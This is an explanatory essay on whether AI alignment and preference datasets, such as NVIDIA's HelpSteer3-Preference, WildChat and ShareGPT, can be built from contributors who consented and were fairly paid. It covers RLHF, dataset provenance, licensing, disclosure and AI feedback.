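# Can alignment and preference datasets be built entirely from consented, fairly paid contributors?

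## What alignment data is, and what consent and fair pay require

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, much of it copied from the web. Alignment data is the material developers use after pretraining to shape how the model behaves. It includes example answers, judgments of which answer is better, written scoring criteria, and records of people trying to provoke harmful output. Some of the people who produce this material are paid, and some volunteer. Others once typed something into a chatbot and do not know that it is now in a training set. Whether all alignment data could come from people who agreed to its use and were fairly paid depends partly on how developers collect it and partly on what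 "agreed" and "fair" mean.

### From pretrained model to assistant

A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates this with Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that researchers built from a Llama 3.1 model, responded to the same prompt by naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

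The classic way to turn the first kind of model into the second has three steps, which OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. First, developers collect demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt (a user's question or request) with a good answer. They train the model to imitate the answers by the same next-token prediction as before, on roughly 10,000 examples. Second, they collect preference comparisons, which are judgments that one of two or more answers to the same prompt is better. They use these to train a reward model, a separate model that scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Third, the assistant generates answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,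 or RLHF. Lambert puts the second and third steps at around 100,000 prompts each, though InstructGPT used only about a third of that.

Developers collect comparisons as well as demonstrations because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert adds in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, that the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

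To build *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people independently judge each pair of replies. Each person read the conversation so far and both replies, rated them on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and explained the rating in a sentence or two. They could look facts up with a search engine but could not ask a chatbot.

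To turn such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired contests. It assigns each answer a positive strength p and takes the probability that A beats B to be A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). If the strength is written as exp(r), where r is the reward model's score, dividing top and bottom by exp(r_A) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

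Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The predicted chance that a person prefers A is then 1/(1 + exp(1 − 2)), or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference matters. In training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the average penalty over the whole dataset, so every recorded judgment has a small effect on the scores.

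Developers now train models in more stages and with more kinds of data. These include rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring an answer to a particular prompt, and red-teaming data, which records people's deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful or wrong output. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer without a human judge. In other areas a model may judge the answer, which is known as AI feedback. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a sequence of demonstrations, reinforcement learning across many kinds of task, more than ten specialised "teacher" models, and a final stage that merges the teachers' skills into one model. That sequence still uses RLHF to train the teacher for chat. Four months later, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reported using newly collected preference data to train its alignment teacher. Human comparisons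 have become a smaller part of the process, but developers still buy them.

### Why full consent looks feasible here

In *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA (2025) reports pretraining a model on 25 trillion tokens of text, with web pages as the largest component. The reward model for the same system drew partly on HelpSteer3 data. HelpSteer3-Preference holds 40,476 comparisons, with conversations averaging 2,638 characters and two replies averaging 1,695 characters each. That makes about 244 million characters, or roughly 60 million tokens at the usual estimate of four characters per token. The pretraining text is about 400,000 times larger, so even a hundred such datasets would amount to less than a thousandth of it.

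The number of people matters more than the number of tokens. Just over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions made the HelpSteer3 judgments, all under contract with two companies, so someone could write to each of them, explain a new use of the data and ask for permission. No comparable list of contributors exists for web text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, counts the people whose writing fills web corpora among the workers behind language models, and notes that many of them contribute without consenting or even knowing. Anyone who wanted to ask them all for permission afterwards would first have to identify them.

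### What consent requires

Consent to the use of one's writing or judgment has four conditions here. It must be informed, so that before contributing people know what the developer will collect, who will receive it, and that it will be used to train models. It must be freely given, so that people can refuse without losing something they need. It must be specific to the use, so agreeing to take part in a university study does not cover training a commercial product. And it must be revocable, so that contributors can later have their material removed.

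A project can satisfy some of these and miss others. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (2024) presents a browser extension through which volunteers donate their conversations with open chatbots. The project does well on being informed and specific, because its notice tells users that their conversations will go into an openly licensed dataset and warns that the content could identify them. It does less well on revocability. Users can delete a conversation during the first 24 hours, before it enters the database, but removing the extension later does not delete what they have already shared. Revocability is the hardest of the four to deliver for any public dataset, because strangers will have copied it. The European Union's data protection regulation has included a right to erasure since 2018, but Ziems and colleagues note that it applies to AI systems only with limitations once collection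 is over.

### What fair pay requires

Fair pay has two conditions. The first is that workers earn at least a living wage, which is enough to cover a decent basic standard of living where they live. Researchers estimate living wages locality by locality. In many places, the legal minimum wage is lower.

The second condition is that the wage must hold over all the hours worked. Annotators are often not paid for the time they spend on training, qualification tests, waiting for tasks, and tasks that the client rejects. Suppose a worker earns $18 an hour for 30 hours of accepted tasks and spends another 15 unpaid hours on everything else. The worker earns $540 for 45 hours, or $12 an hour. If the local living wage is $15 an hour, this worker earns less than that despite the advertised rate of $18.

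A dataset has to meet the consent and fair pay requirements separately. A person with no other source of income may sign a clear and complete consent form for work at $2 an hour. The signature shows that the worker understood the terms, but it does little to show that they were free to refuse, and it does not make the rate fair. An annotator who believes the task is a psychology experiment has not agreed to let the client train a chatbot on the answers, even if the work is well paid.

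Volunteers who contribute to a public dataset out of enthusiasm are not wronged in the way underpaid workers are. But they consented and were not paid, so a developer who calls their data "fairly paid" is misdescribing it.

### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that everyone consented and was fairly paid can be made at three levels. The label-level claim is the weakest and covers only the people who judged the answers. The dataset-level claim also covers everyone who wrote the prompts or answers in the dataset. The model-level claim adds the people whose text trained the models that generated or judged the answers.

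HelpSteer3-Preference comes close to meeting the label-level claim but fails the dataset-level one. According to Wang and colleagues, the vendors obtained consent for model training from every annotator. One vendor, Scale AI, cites the Anker methodology, a method for estimating living wages, among the standards behind its pay. The other, Translated, promises only the local minimum wage, though it limits sign-ups and matches workers with jobs, which cuts the unpaid time they spend looking for work. The dataset therefore meets the label-level claim if annotators received what the vendors' policies promise over all their hours, if Translated's rates reached a living wage where its annotators live, and if annotators can still withdraw.

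The dataset fails on its prompts, which NVIDIA took from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT: 16,920 samples draw on ShareGPT and 23,556 on WildChat. ShareGPT began as a browser extension for sharing one's chats. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) treats use of the extension as willing consent to collection. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) points out that the conversations contain names and personal experiences, that users may not have expected them to be displayed publicly, and that the collection nonetheless became a popular source for fine-tuning other models. The second view is more convincing, because choosing to share a conversation doesn't show that the user would agree to its use in training a model.

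WildChat did better on consent but no better on pay. *WildChat* (2024) reports that users first saw an explicit agreement on data collection, use and sharing, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) reports that they got free access to a chatbot in return. Free access is not a living wage, so the dataset does not meet the standard, which requires both consent and fair pay. The users may not have been exploited, since they were asking for help with their own affairs rather than working, but the dataset would still not count as fairly paid.

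Wang and colleagues did not want ChatGPT-generated text in their dataset, so they replaced the chatbot's replies in the earlier exchanges with replies from other models, but kept the users' messages.

At the model level, the contributors include far more people. Seventeen models generated the HelpSteer3 answers, and such models are pretrained on large amounts of other people's writing. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, for comparison, filtered web pages and synthetic text made from them account for about 49% of the tokens in the first phase of pretraining. A developer can't easily avoid the problem by having people write every answer. Lambert reports that preference comparisons work best when they are on-policy, meaning that people judge answers from the model in training or a closely related one. A developer who follows that advice and makes the model-level claim is therefore making a claim about its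 own model's pretraining text. Replacing human judges with AI feedback does not help at this level either, because the judging model has a pretraining corpus too.

### Where contributors come from

Dataset builders find contributors in three main ways. One is through a crowdsourcing platform, a marketplace for small online tasks, where the builder posts the work and sets the pay directly. The University of Oxford team that built the PRISM preference dataset recruited participants this way on Prolific.

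A data vendor, such as Scale AI or Translated, recruits, manages and pays contributors, then sells the resulting data. The client may never deal with the contributors. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models.

Unpaid volunteers contribute out of interest or in exchange for using a tool. More than 13,000 volunteers wrote and rated conversations for OpenAssistant, a project of the German non-profit LAION. Visitors to LMArena choose between replies from two anonymous models.

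These arrangements give the developer different degrees of control over consent, wages and the quality of the judgments. The question is whether a developer could use one or more of them to build all the alignment data a competitive model needs from people who consented and were fairly paid, and for which of the three claims this would hold.

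## Tracing every human contribution in a dataset

To check a dataset against the three claims, an auditor takes one finished record, lists every piece of text or number in it, and finds out who made each piece, under what terms and for what pay. In a preference dataset, the pieces are the prompt, the answers, the label, any written justification for the label, the annotators' guidelines, and any model that judged the answers. If a piece comes from an earlier dataset, the auditor traces it back through that dataset, and any before it, to the people who wrote it or the model that generated it.

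The published file does not show everyone who worked on it. *HelpSteer* (2023), which describes the first dataset in NVIDIA's series, reports that each annotation went through at least two human reviews at Scale AI. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each comparison. They dropped the comparison entirely if those three differed by more than two points, or if any annotator had marked both answers as invalid. A pay calculation that starts from the published file will miss the time people spent on reviews and discarded ratings.

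### HelpSteer3-Preference, piece by piece

For HelpSteer3-Preference, the procedure gives this inventory:

| Component | Who made it | Terms | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts on general topics, science and mathematics (23,556 comparisons) | WildChat users | Two-step agreement to collection and publication | Free use of a chatbot |
| Prompts on programming and in languages other than English (16,920 comparisons) | ShareGPT users | Use of a link-sharing browser extension | None |
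| Answers, and the assistant's earlier replies | 17 language models | Licences from the models' developers, plus one contract | Usually none for the authors of the training text |
| Ratings and written justifications | Over 6,400 annotators | Consent to model training, through the vendors | Vendors' pay policies, without published rates |
| Guidelines | NVIDIA's researchers | Employment | Presumably salaries |
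| Judge model | None, since people made every judgment | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The ratings are the best-documented contribution, since the annotators consented to model training. But Wang and colleagues describe that consent in a single sentence, and an outsider cannot tell from it whether annotators could decline and keep their other work on the platform, or whether they can still withdraw.

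The paper describes the vendors' pay policies but gives no hourly figures. It does give the annotators' locations. Of the annotators who judged general questions, 57% were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. For programming, the largest groups were in the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). Because living wages vary by location, an average rate for the whole project would be little help in judging whether the pay was fair.

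Most annotators contributed only a little. Three retained ratings for each of 40,476 comparisons come to about 121,000, an average of 19 per person. Annotators for the original HelpSteer had to complete a training course and pass preliminary assignments before they could join. If the HelpSteer3 vendors had similar requirements and did not pay for that work, a large share of the hours spent by someone who completed 19 ratings could have been unpaid.

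Each written justification is 10 to 50 words long, so the retained ratings come with 1.2 to 6 million words of original writing. A consent form for this work has to cover publishing people's prose as well as using their ratings.

The label-level claim therefore still depends on pay and withdrawal, while the prompts and answers rule out the two stronger claims.

### What WildChat and ShareGPT users agreed to

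WildChat is a dataset of conversations between the public and two free chatbots, one running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, put the chatbots online in April 2023 and let people use them without an account. By May 2024 the researchers had collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses.

According to *WildChat*, users first saw an agreement that let the team collect their messages and technical details about their devices, and use them for "research purposes, service improvement, and product development". It also allowed the team to publish the data, share it with third parties and keep it for as long as necessary. A second window then asked users to confirm that their data could be published or shared, and the chatbot opened only after they accepted both.

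These users plainly agreed to publication. It is less clear whether they agreed to let another company train a model on their conversations, because that depends on a generous reading of "product development". Withdrawal is even harder because users have no accounts. This protects their privacy, but someone who wants a conversation removed has no login to prove that it is theirs.

WildChat's creators used automated tools to remove names, phone numbers and similar details before release, but the tools missed some. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), other researchers later notified the creators of additional personal information, which the creators took steps to remove.

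It is unclear whether every record in later releases has a human contributor at all. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analyses a version with 4.8 million conversations and finds huge spikes in daily traffic towards the end. It uses only conversations from before September 2024, to avoid most of what it calls non-conversational activity. HelpSteer3's prompts come from the earlier release, which stops before those spikes.

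By contrast, the Chrome Web Store page for the *ShareGPT* extension invited users to share permanent links to their ChatGPT conversations "with your friends". The project's description, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, also advertised a public page for browsing examples and an interface that let other programs fetch data. An attentive user could have worked out that strangers might read a shared conversation, but neither description presents the extension as a way to supply training data.

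The team behind Vicuna, an early open chatbot, gathered conversations through ShareGPT's public interface and trained on about 125,000 of them, according to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). *Baize* (2023) warned at the time that this source might have legal as well as privacy problems, since users might own the copyright in what they had typed. Vicuna's developers kept their copy private. The European Open Source AI Index quotes their documentation: "We will not release the ShareGPT dataset". Other copies went up on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, where anyone could download them.

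Some of the people mentioned in these conversations never used the extension. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* examined 200 ShareGPT conversations closely and found that users had disclosed other people's identifying details as well as their own. A user who pastes in a colleague's email cannot consent on the colleague's behalf. NVIDIA filtered its prompts for personal information and told annotators to flag and skip any task that still contained real names, addresses or phone numbers. These steps reduce the harm, but the people whose details were shared still have not consented.

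Researchers still collect data in much the same way. *ShareChat* (2025) gathers conversations from links that users created with the chatbots' own sharing features. Its safeguards are better than those of 2023, with approval from an ethics board, several rounds of de-identification and a licence limited to research. The argument that users consented still rests on their having once made a link.

Developers can also commission prompts or generate them from templates. The original HelpSteer used 10,459 prompts, of which Scale AI supplied about half and the rest came from templates. NVIDIA took over 95% of the prompts for its next dataset from ShareGPT because, according to *HelpSteer2* (2024), the collection covers a diverse range of real-world uses. Commissioned prompts would have solved the consent problem but would have been somewhat less realistic.

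Paid donation might avoid that drawback. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) recruited 300 ChatGPT users on Prolific and paid them to request their own chat histories under European data protection law and share them. Participants gave explicit consent after receiving an explanation of the risks. Their conversations were longer than WildChat's and continued over longer periods. The project collected them to study how people use chatbots, so a developer could follow the same procedure but would need a consent form that names model training.

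### Why an open licence is not consent

A licence records what a copyright holder allows others to do with a work. It also records contributors' consent when they choose the licence themselves and understand what it permits. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* comes close to this, because volunteers know about the open licence before they donate. They can also ask the project at any time to remove all their conversations from its dataset.

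The users whose prompts appear in HelpSteer3 had no such role. WildChat's creators first released it under the Allen Institute's ImpACT licences. Wang and colleagues list it under ODC-By, a licence for databases. They released HelpSteer3-Preference under CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone reuse the material, including commercially, if they give credit. The licence on the users' messages changed twice without any change to the agreement the users had clicked through.

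A developer can learn nothing about individual authors from an ODC-By license. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Common Pile v0.1* that the license applies to a collection as a whole and not to the documents inside, whose authors keep their copyright.

ShareGPT's label is weaker still. Wang and colleagues list the collection under CC0, a declaration that places a work in the public domain. Only the copyright owner can make that declaration, so it is valid only if the users made it themselves. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for the redistribution of copyrighted work under an incorrect licence, typically by someone who does not hold the rights. They left several well-known text collections out of their own dataset because they could not be confident that the licences came from the copyright holders.

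Even a genuine open licence may fall short of consent. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that an author who chose one did not necessarily have language model training in mind. Someone who answered programming questions on Stack Exchange in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, accepted a licence that allows reuse but did not agree to have the answers used to train language models.

NVIDIA was more careful about permissions from companies. It generated answers only with models whose terms allow commercial use, and for two models from the company Mistral it relied on a contract that let it publish their answers under CC-BY-4.0. According to *HelpSteer2*, NVIDIA replaced the chatbot's replies in ShareGPT conversations because they might come from models with restrictive licences. It relied on the two collections' licences for the users' messages.

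The same commercial concern applies to datasets labelled by a model. UltraFeedback and Nectar, two preference datasets from 2023, used GPT-4 as the judge, and Wang and colleagues note that OpenAI's terms of use can limit such data in some commercial settings. Those terms protect OpenAI's business interests and have no bearing on whether the people whose writing trained GPT-4 consented. Switching to a judge with a more permissive licence solves the contractual problem but brings a developer no closer to a model-level claim.

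### How far back consent must reach

Generated answers can depend on earlier alignment work as well as on pretraining text. NVIDIA filled in the assistant's side of longer conversations in HelpSteer2 with a model it had fine-tuned on the OpenAssistant volunteers' conversations and on HH-RLHF, which Anthropic built from crowdworkers' judgments in 2022. An inventory that records these replies as "generated by a model" leaves out those volunteers and crowdworkers. Whether it should include them is disputed.

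One reason to stop tracing at the dataset is that its builder can change the prompts, the annotators and the terms they work under, but usually did not choose the pretraining text of the models it uses. If training on that text wronged the people who wrote it, the wrong took place before the alignment dataset existed, and a few thousand generated answers add little to it.

Another reason is that nobody yet has a reliable method for tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it, which Kandpal and colleagues describe as an active area of research. Without one, a builder cannot say whose writing contributed to a given answer or what those people should receive.

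There is also a practical argument against counting every upstream author, which is that almost no dataset with model-written answers could pass today. A builder who pays a living wage would fail along with one who pays $2 an hour, so neither would have a reason to improve.

Generated data can hide the people whose data went into making it. Whitney and Norman (2024) make this argument about face recognition in *Real Risks of Fake Data*. Developers can train on artificial faces instead of photographs of real people, but those faces often derive from real photographs, whose subjects may never have agreed. Whitney and Norman worry especially about enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models that they trained on improperly collected data, but its power to do so has depended on the absence of consent, which is harder to establish when the training data is synthetic.

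The same thing can happen with text. Suppose a developer holds 10,000 demonstrations that it has no permission to use. It trains a model on them, has the model write 10,000 new ones and deletes the originals. The new dataset has no human authors, so it automatically meets the dataset-level claim, even though the original authors' work still shapes the assistant. If tracing always stops at the dataset, developers have an incentive to do this.

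This objection defeats any dataset-level claim that treats generated text as having no history. It is weaker against a builder who states which level the claim covers and names the models used. A reasonable compromise is to exclude pretraining text from the dataset-level claim but require the builder to trace any alignment data it used to train the generating model. NVIDIA could do this for HelpSteer2, since it knows which two datasets it used. The rule would also apply to the developer with the 10,000 demonstrations.

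Whitney and Norman accept synthetic data when developers generate it from real data whose subjects properly consented. To meet that condition with a language model, a developer would need a base model (one that has only been pretrained) whose training text was used with permission.

### Base models trained on permitted text

Kandpal and colleagues assembled the Common Pile to test how well models can be pretrained on permitted text alone. It contains eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, software code, government documents and old books. They excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation. They also excluded text generated by language models, because it is unsettled whether anyone can freely license the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. They then trained two models of 7 billion parameters, Comma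 v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, which performed comparably to Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size. Those Llama models date from 2023 and are far behind today's best systems, but the experiment shows that a useful model can be trained without unlicensed text.

Stricter rules leave less text to train on. KL3M, another dataset of permitted text, excludes work under the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses and consists almost entirely of government documents. It holds three terabytes, and in a controlled comparison, models trained on the Common Pile were substantially more capable than those trained on KL3M. However, KL3M may come closer to fair pay, since salaried officials presumably wrote many of its documents as part of their jobs. Most authors in the Common Pile received nothing from the people who trained on their work. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the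 people who wrote ordinary pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

Two European public projects give people more say than ordinary web scraping does. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss model, respect website owners' requests to keep their pages out of AI training, and the Dutch project GPT-NL has sought text through agreements with publishers. But an opt-out is weaker than consent. Kandpal and colleagues report that the number of websites blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) rose sharply in mid-2023 as awareness of the practice spread, so many of those owners had presumably not objected earlier because they did not know about it. The decision to block a crawler also belongs to the website's owner, and the people who wrote the pages may have no say. Journalists may likewise have no say in their publisher's agreement.

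The Comma models are permitted base models, but they have had no alignment training, so whoever turns one into an assistant has to supply the demonstrations and comparisons. Using HelpSteer3-Preference would bring in answers from 17 outside models and prompts from ShareGPT, and using UltraFeedback would bring in GPT-4's judgments. For the model-level claim to remain true, the developer would have to commission prompts and have annotators judge answers from Comma itself. Those comparisons would also be on-policy, as Lambert recommends.

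### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely carry out such an audit on a commercial model. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) looked for answers to ten questions about alignment data in the public documentation of six model series: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Developers were mostly open about the form of the task, such as whether annotators compared answers or edited them. They gave few details about how they selected and trained annotators, chose prompts or filtered the results. Chalkidis also finds that developers do not disclose in recent documentation how they collect human feedback, and warns that this obscures the labour involved.

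The survey's questions cover hiring, prompts, filtering, data volume and whether the company published the data. None covers what annotators agreed to or earned, so a developer could answer all ten in full without documenting consent or pay.

Open models are not much better. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent releases of human preference data, but even HelpSteer3-Preference doesn't include pay rates. Contracts partly explain the lack of open data. According to Lambert, vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data openly. NVIDIA's releases show that a buyer can get different terms, at least if it is a large customer. Many new teams avoid the issue by using AI feedback or an existing reward model, which leaves them with even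 less to disclose about the people involved.

### The minimum record

A yes-or-no questionnaire would not be enough to establish whether contributors consented. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a collection of prompts and images from users of the image generator Stable Diffusion, comes with a standard form that includes a question about whether people consented to the collection and use of their data. *DiffusionDB* answers that using the tool implied consent, but states elsewhere on the form that users were not notified of this particular collection. Readers can judge the answer only because the form includes these explanations. If it had allowed only yes or no, the dataset would have looked fully consented.

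An outsider who wants to check any of the three claims needs at least the following:

- For each component, the number of people who made it and when, or the name and version of the model that generated it.
- The exact wording that contributors saw before they agreed, and what they would have lost by refusing.
- For material from an earlier dataset, the terms that the original contributors accepted, in addition to the licence on the copy.
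- Total pay and total hours by country, with training, reviews and discarded work included, and the living wage used for comparison.
- For generated text or judgments, any alignment data that the builder used to train the model responsible.
- How contributors can withdraw, and which versions of the dataset a withdrawal affects.

Builders can publish all of this without naming contributors. In countries with few annotators, pay figures might identify someone, so builders could combine the figures for neighbouring countries with similar living costs and show the full figures to an independent auditor.

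## How many human judgments are needed, and what AI feedback can replace

Whether a developer can get consent from everyone who contributes to an alignment dataset, and pay them, depends on how many contributors the dataset needs. Published datasets range from 1,000 example answers to more than a million human comparisons, and models now do much of the judging that people used to do. Cost is a strong reason for developers to switch. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that a human comparison costs a dollar or more as of 2026, while one from a leading model costs less than a cent.

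### Dataset sizes since 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 12,725 prompts with demonstrations and 33,207 prompts for which contractors ranked between four and nine answers. Ranking K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The rankings therefore contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. That count can greatly overstate how many decisions people made, because the comparisons within one ranking are closely related. When OpenAI shuffled them together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted.

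OpenAI's customers wrote 26,584 of the prompts used for ranking, at an average of 5.35 each, which implies about 5,000 customers. Whenever they switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it could train future models on what they typed. A claim that everyone who contributed to the dataset consented and was fairly paid has to cover these customers as well as the 40 contractors.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) tested how few demonstrations a model needs. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. The paper concluded that a model learns almost everything it knows in pretraining, and that fine-tuning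 mainly teaches it the format of a good answer.

Still, people preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time. LIMA also gave unsafe answers to 4 of 10 prompts with malicious intent, after training on only 13 examples that dealt with such requests. Even this small dataset was not built entirely from consented, fairly paid contributors. It included 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, whose users had agreed at most to the sites' terms, and another 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200. A small team could write replacements for the other 800 at little cost.

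Meta worked on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 comparisons. Meta stopped collecting demonstrations and put more effort into comparisons when it noticed that the model's answers were often as good as the human-written ones. Its annotators wrote each prompt before choosing between two answers, which suggests that a large developer can commission hundreds of thousands of prompts instead of taking them from chatbot users. However, Meta also mixed in samples from public datasets, the largest of which held over a million comparisons from Stack Exchange.

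No recent open dataset of human comparisons comes close to that size. HelpSteer3-Preference, one of the largest, is one thirty-fifth as big. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 visitors to the website that became LMArena. The biggest public collections now consist mostly of AI judgments. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and had people check only a small part of them.

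| Dataset | Date | Size | Place in current practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 12,725 demonstration prompts, 33,207 ranking prompts | History: models now write most demonstrations |
| LIMA | 2023 | 1,000 demonstrations | History: widely used synthetic sets hold a million or more |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 27,540 demonstrations, 1,418,091 comparisons | History: developers now add AI feedback and automatic checks |
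| Chatbot Arena | January 2024 | About 240,000 votes | Still collecting, as LMArena |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | Among the largest recent open human datasets |
| SynPref-40M (Skywork) | 2025 | 40 million pairs, mostly with AI labels | Current: human labels guide AI judges |

### Why one dataset is not enough

As training changes a model, it starts to produce answers unlike any that annotators have judged, and the reward model scores them less accurately. Meta therefore gathered new comparisons every week, using the latest versions of its assistant. Lambert counts 14 rounds, which makes about 100,000 comparisons per round. More data was still improving the reward models at the end.

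Older comparisons are still somewhat useful. Meta saw no harm from adding public datasets that compare other models' answers. Liu and colleagues trained only on pairs from existing collections, and their best 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven benchmarks they used. But they note that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor guide to how well it works in training. Lambert recommends on-policy data but acknowledges that the need for it is not well documented. A fixed public dataset is probably a good starting point for a new model, but it is unlikely to replace fresh judgments adequately.

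Demonstrations stay useful longer than comparisons because developers train a base model on them directly, so they don't have to match an earlier version's answers. A developer could pay for a consented set of demonstrations once and reuse it for years, but would have to pay for new comparisons for each model.

Lambert thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of purchased data never contributes to a final model. He describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries, in which the buyer uses the early batches to refine the instructions and throws out more of them than of the later ones. The data may also be out of date by the time a team is ready to train on it. Annotators have still worked those hours, so a developer who wants to pay fairly has to pay for them. Repeated rounds of collection also affect consent, since a form that names one model does not cover the next.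 Asking for consent again would be easier with a stable group of annotators who return for each round.

### What the substitutes replace

Anthropic introduced AI feedback in 2022 to take over one kind of judgment, which of two answers is less harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wrote 16 principles for a model to apply in place of human labels. Their procedure had five steps:

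1. A model that was already helpful, thanks to training on human comparisons, answered a prompt that invited harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. The researchers gave the model a randomly chosen principle and had it criticise its answer and then rewrite it. They repeated this until they had four revisions.
3. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions.
4. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model received both answers and a principle, and the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label.
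5. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, and used it for reinforcement learning.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The test somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, while the older human labels had tended to reward evasion. The mismatch also shows an advantage of written principles, since a developer that changes its mind about evasive answers can edit a sentence and rerun the feedback model without paying people to redo tens of thousands of comparisons.

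The method removed the work of choosing between harmful answers, but people still did most of their earlier tasks. They made 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness and 18,409 more to test the finished models. They also wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts by trying to bait a model into saying something harmful. A model wrote the rest by imitating examples.

Synthetic demonstrations have replaced more human work than AI feedback has. A strong model writes the answers, and the developer filters them and trains another model on the result. According to Lambert, this has largely replaced human writers except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because models now write better answers than most people can produce in bulk. Synthetic datasets have grown from 52,000 examples and about 10 million tokens in Alpaca, released in 2023, to over a million examples and about 10 billion tokens in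 OpenThoughts 3, released in 2025.

Models can also write many of the prompts for those answers. *ALMA* (2024) started with 5,000 seed prompts. The researchers repeatedly showed a base model three to five of them and had it write another, which produced 100 million distinct prompts. Common kinds of request dominated the collection, so the researchers sorted it into a million clusters and drew at most one prompt from each cluster in a training round. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used no seed prompts. GPT-4 wrote 27,715 prompts in Chinese from a list of 724 university subjects, 65 models answered them, and GPT-4 judged a selection of the answers. The only human judgments came from three PhD students who checked a sample of 300 pairs.

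Software can check some results by comparing the model's final answer with a reference answer or running the model's program against tests, and it rewards the model if the result passes. This also works for instructions that software can check, such as a request for a poem in which every sentence begins with "g". People don't have to compare answers, but they still have to write the problems, reference answers and tests. This work takes more skill than choosing between two replies, and if a reference answer is wrong, the software rewards the model for matching it.

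Rubrics extend this approach to questions without a single correct answer. In Lambert's example, a curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. The rubric's ten criteria include strict rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and looser principles, such as clear organisation. A judge model scores each answer against the criteria, and reinforcement learning trains the assistant to give higher-scoring answers.

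Models usually write the rubrics as well. In one set of instructions that Lambert reproduces, a model receives a science question with an ideal answer and writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria. The human contribution is then the ideal answer. If a model can't be trusted to know what a correct diagnosis or legal opinion must contain, an expert has to write the answer or the criteria. A rubric can score any number of attempts at the same prompt, so a developer may need fewer people than for comparisons. But each person writes more original text and has scarcer skills, which makes clear terms of use and proper pay more important.

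### How human and AI judgments differ

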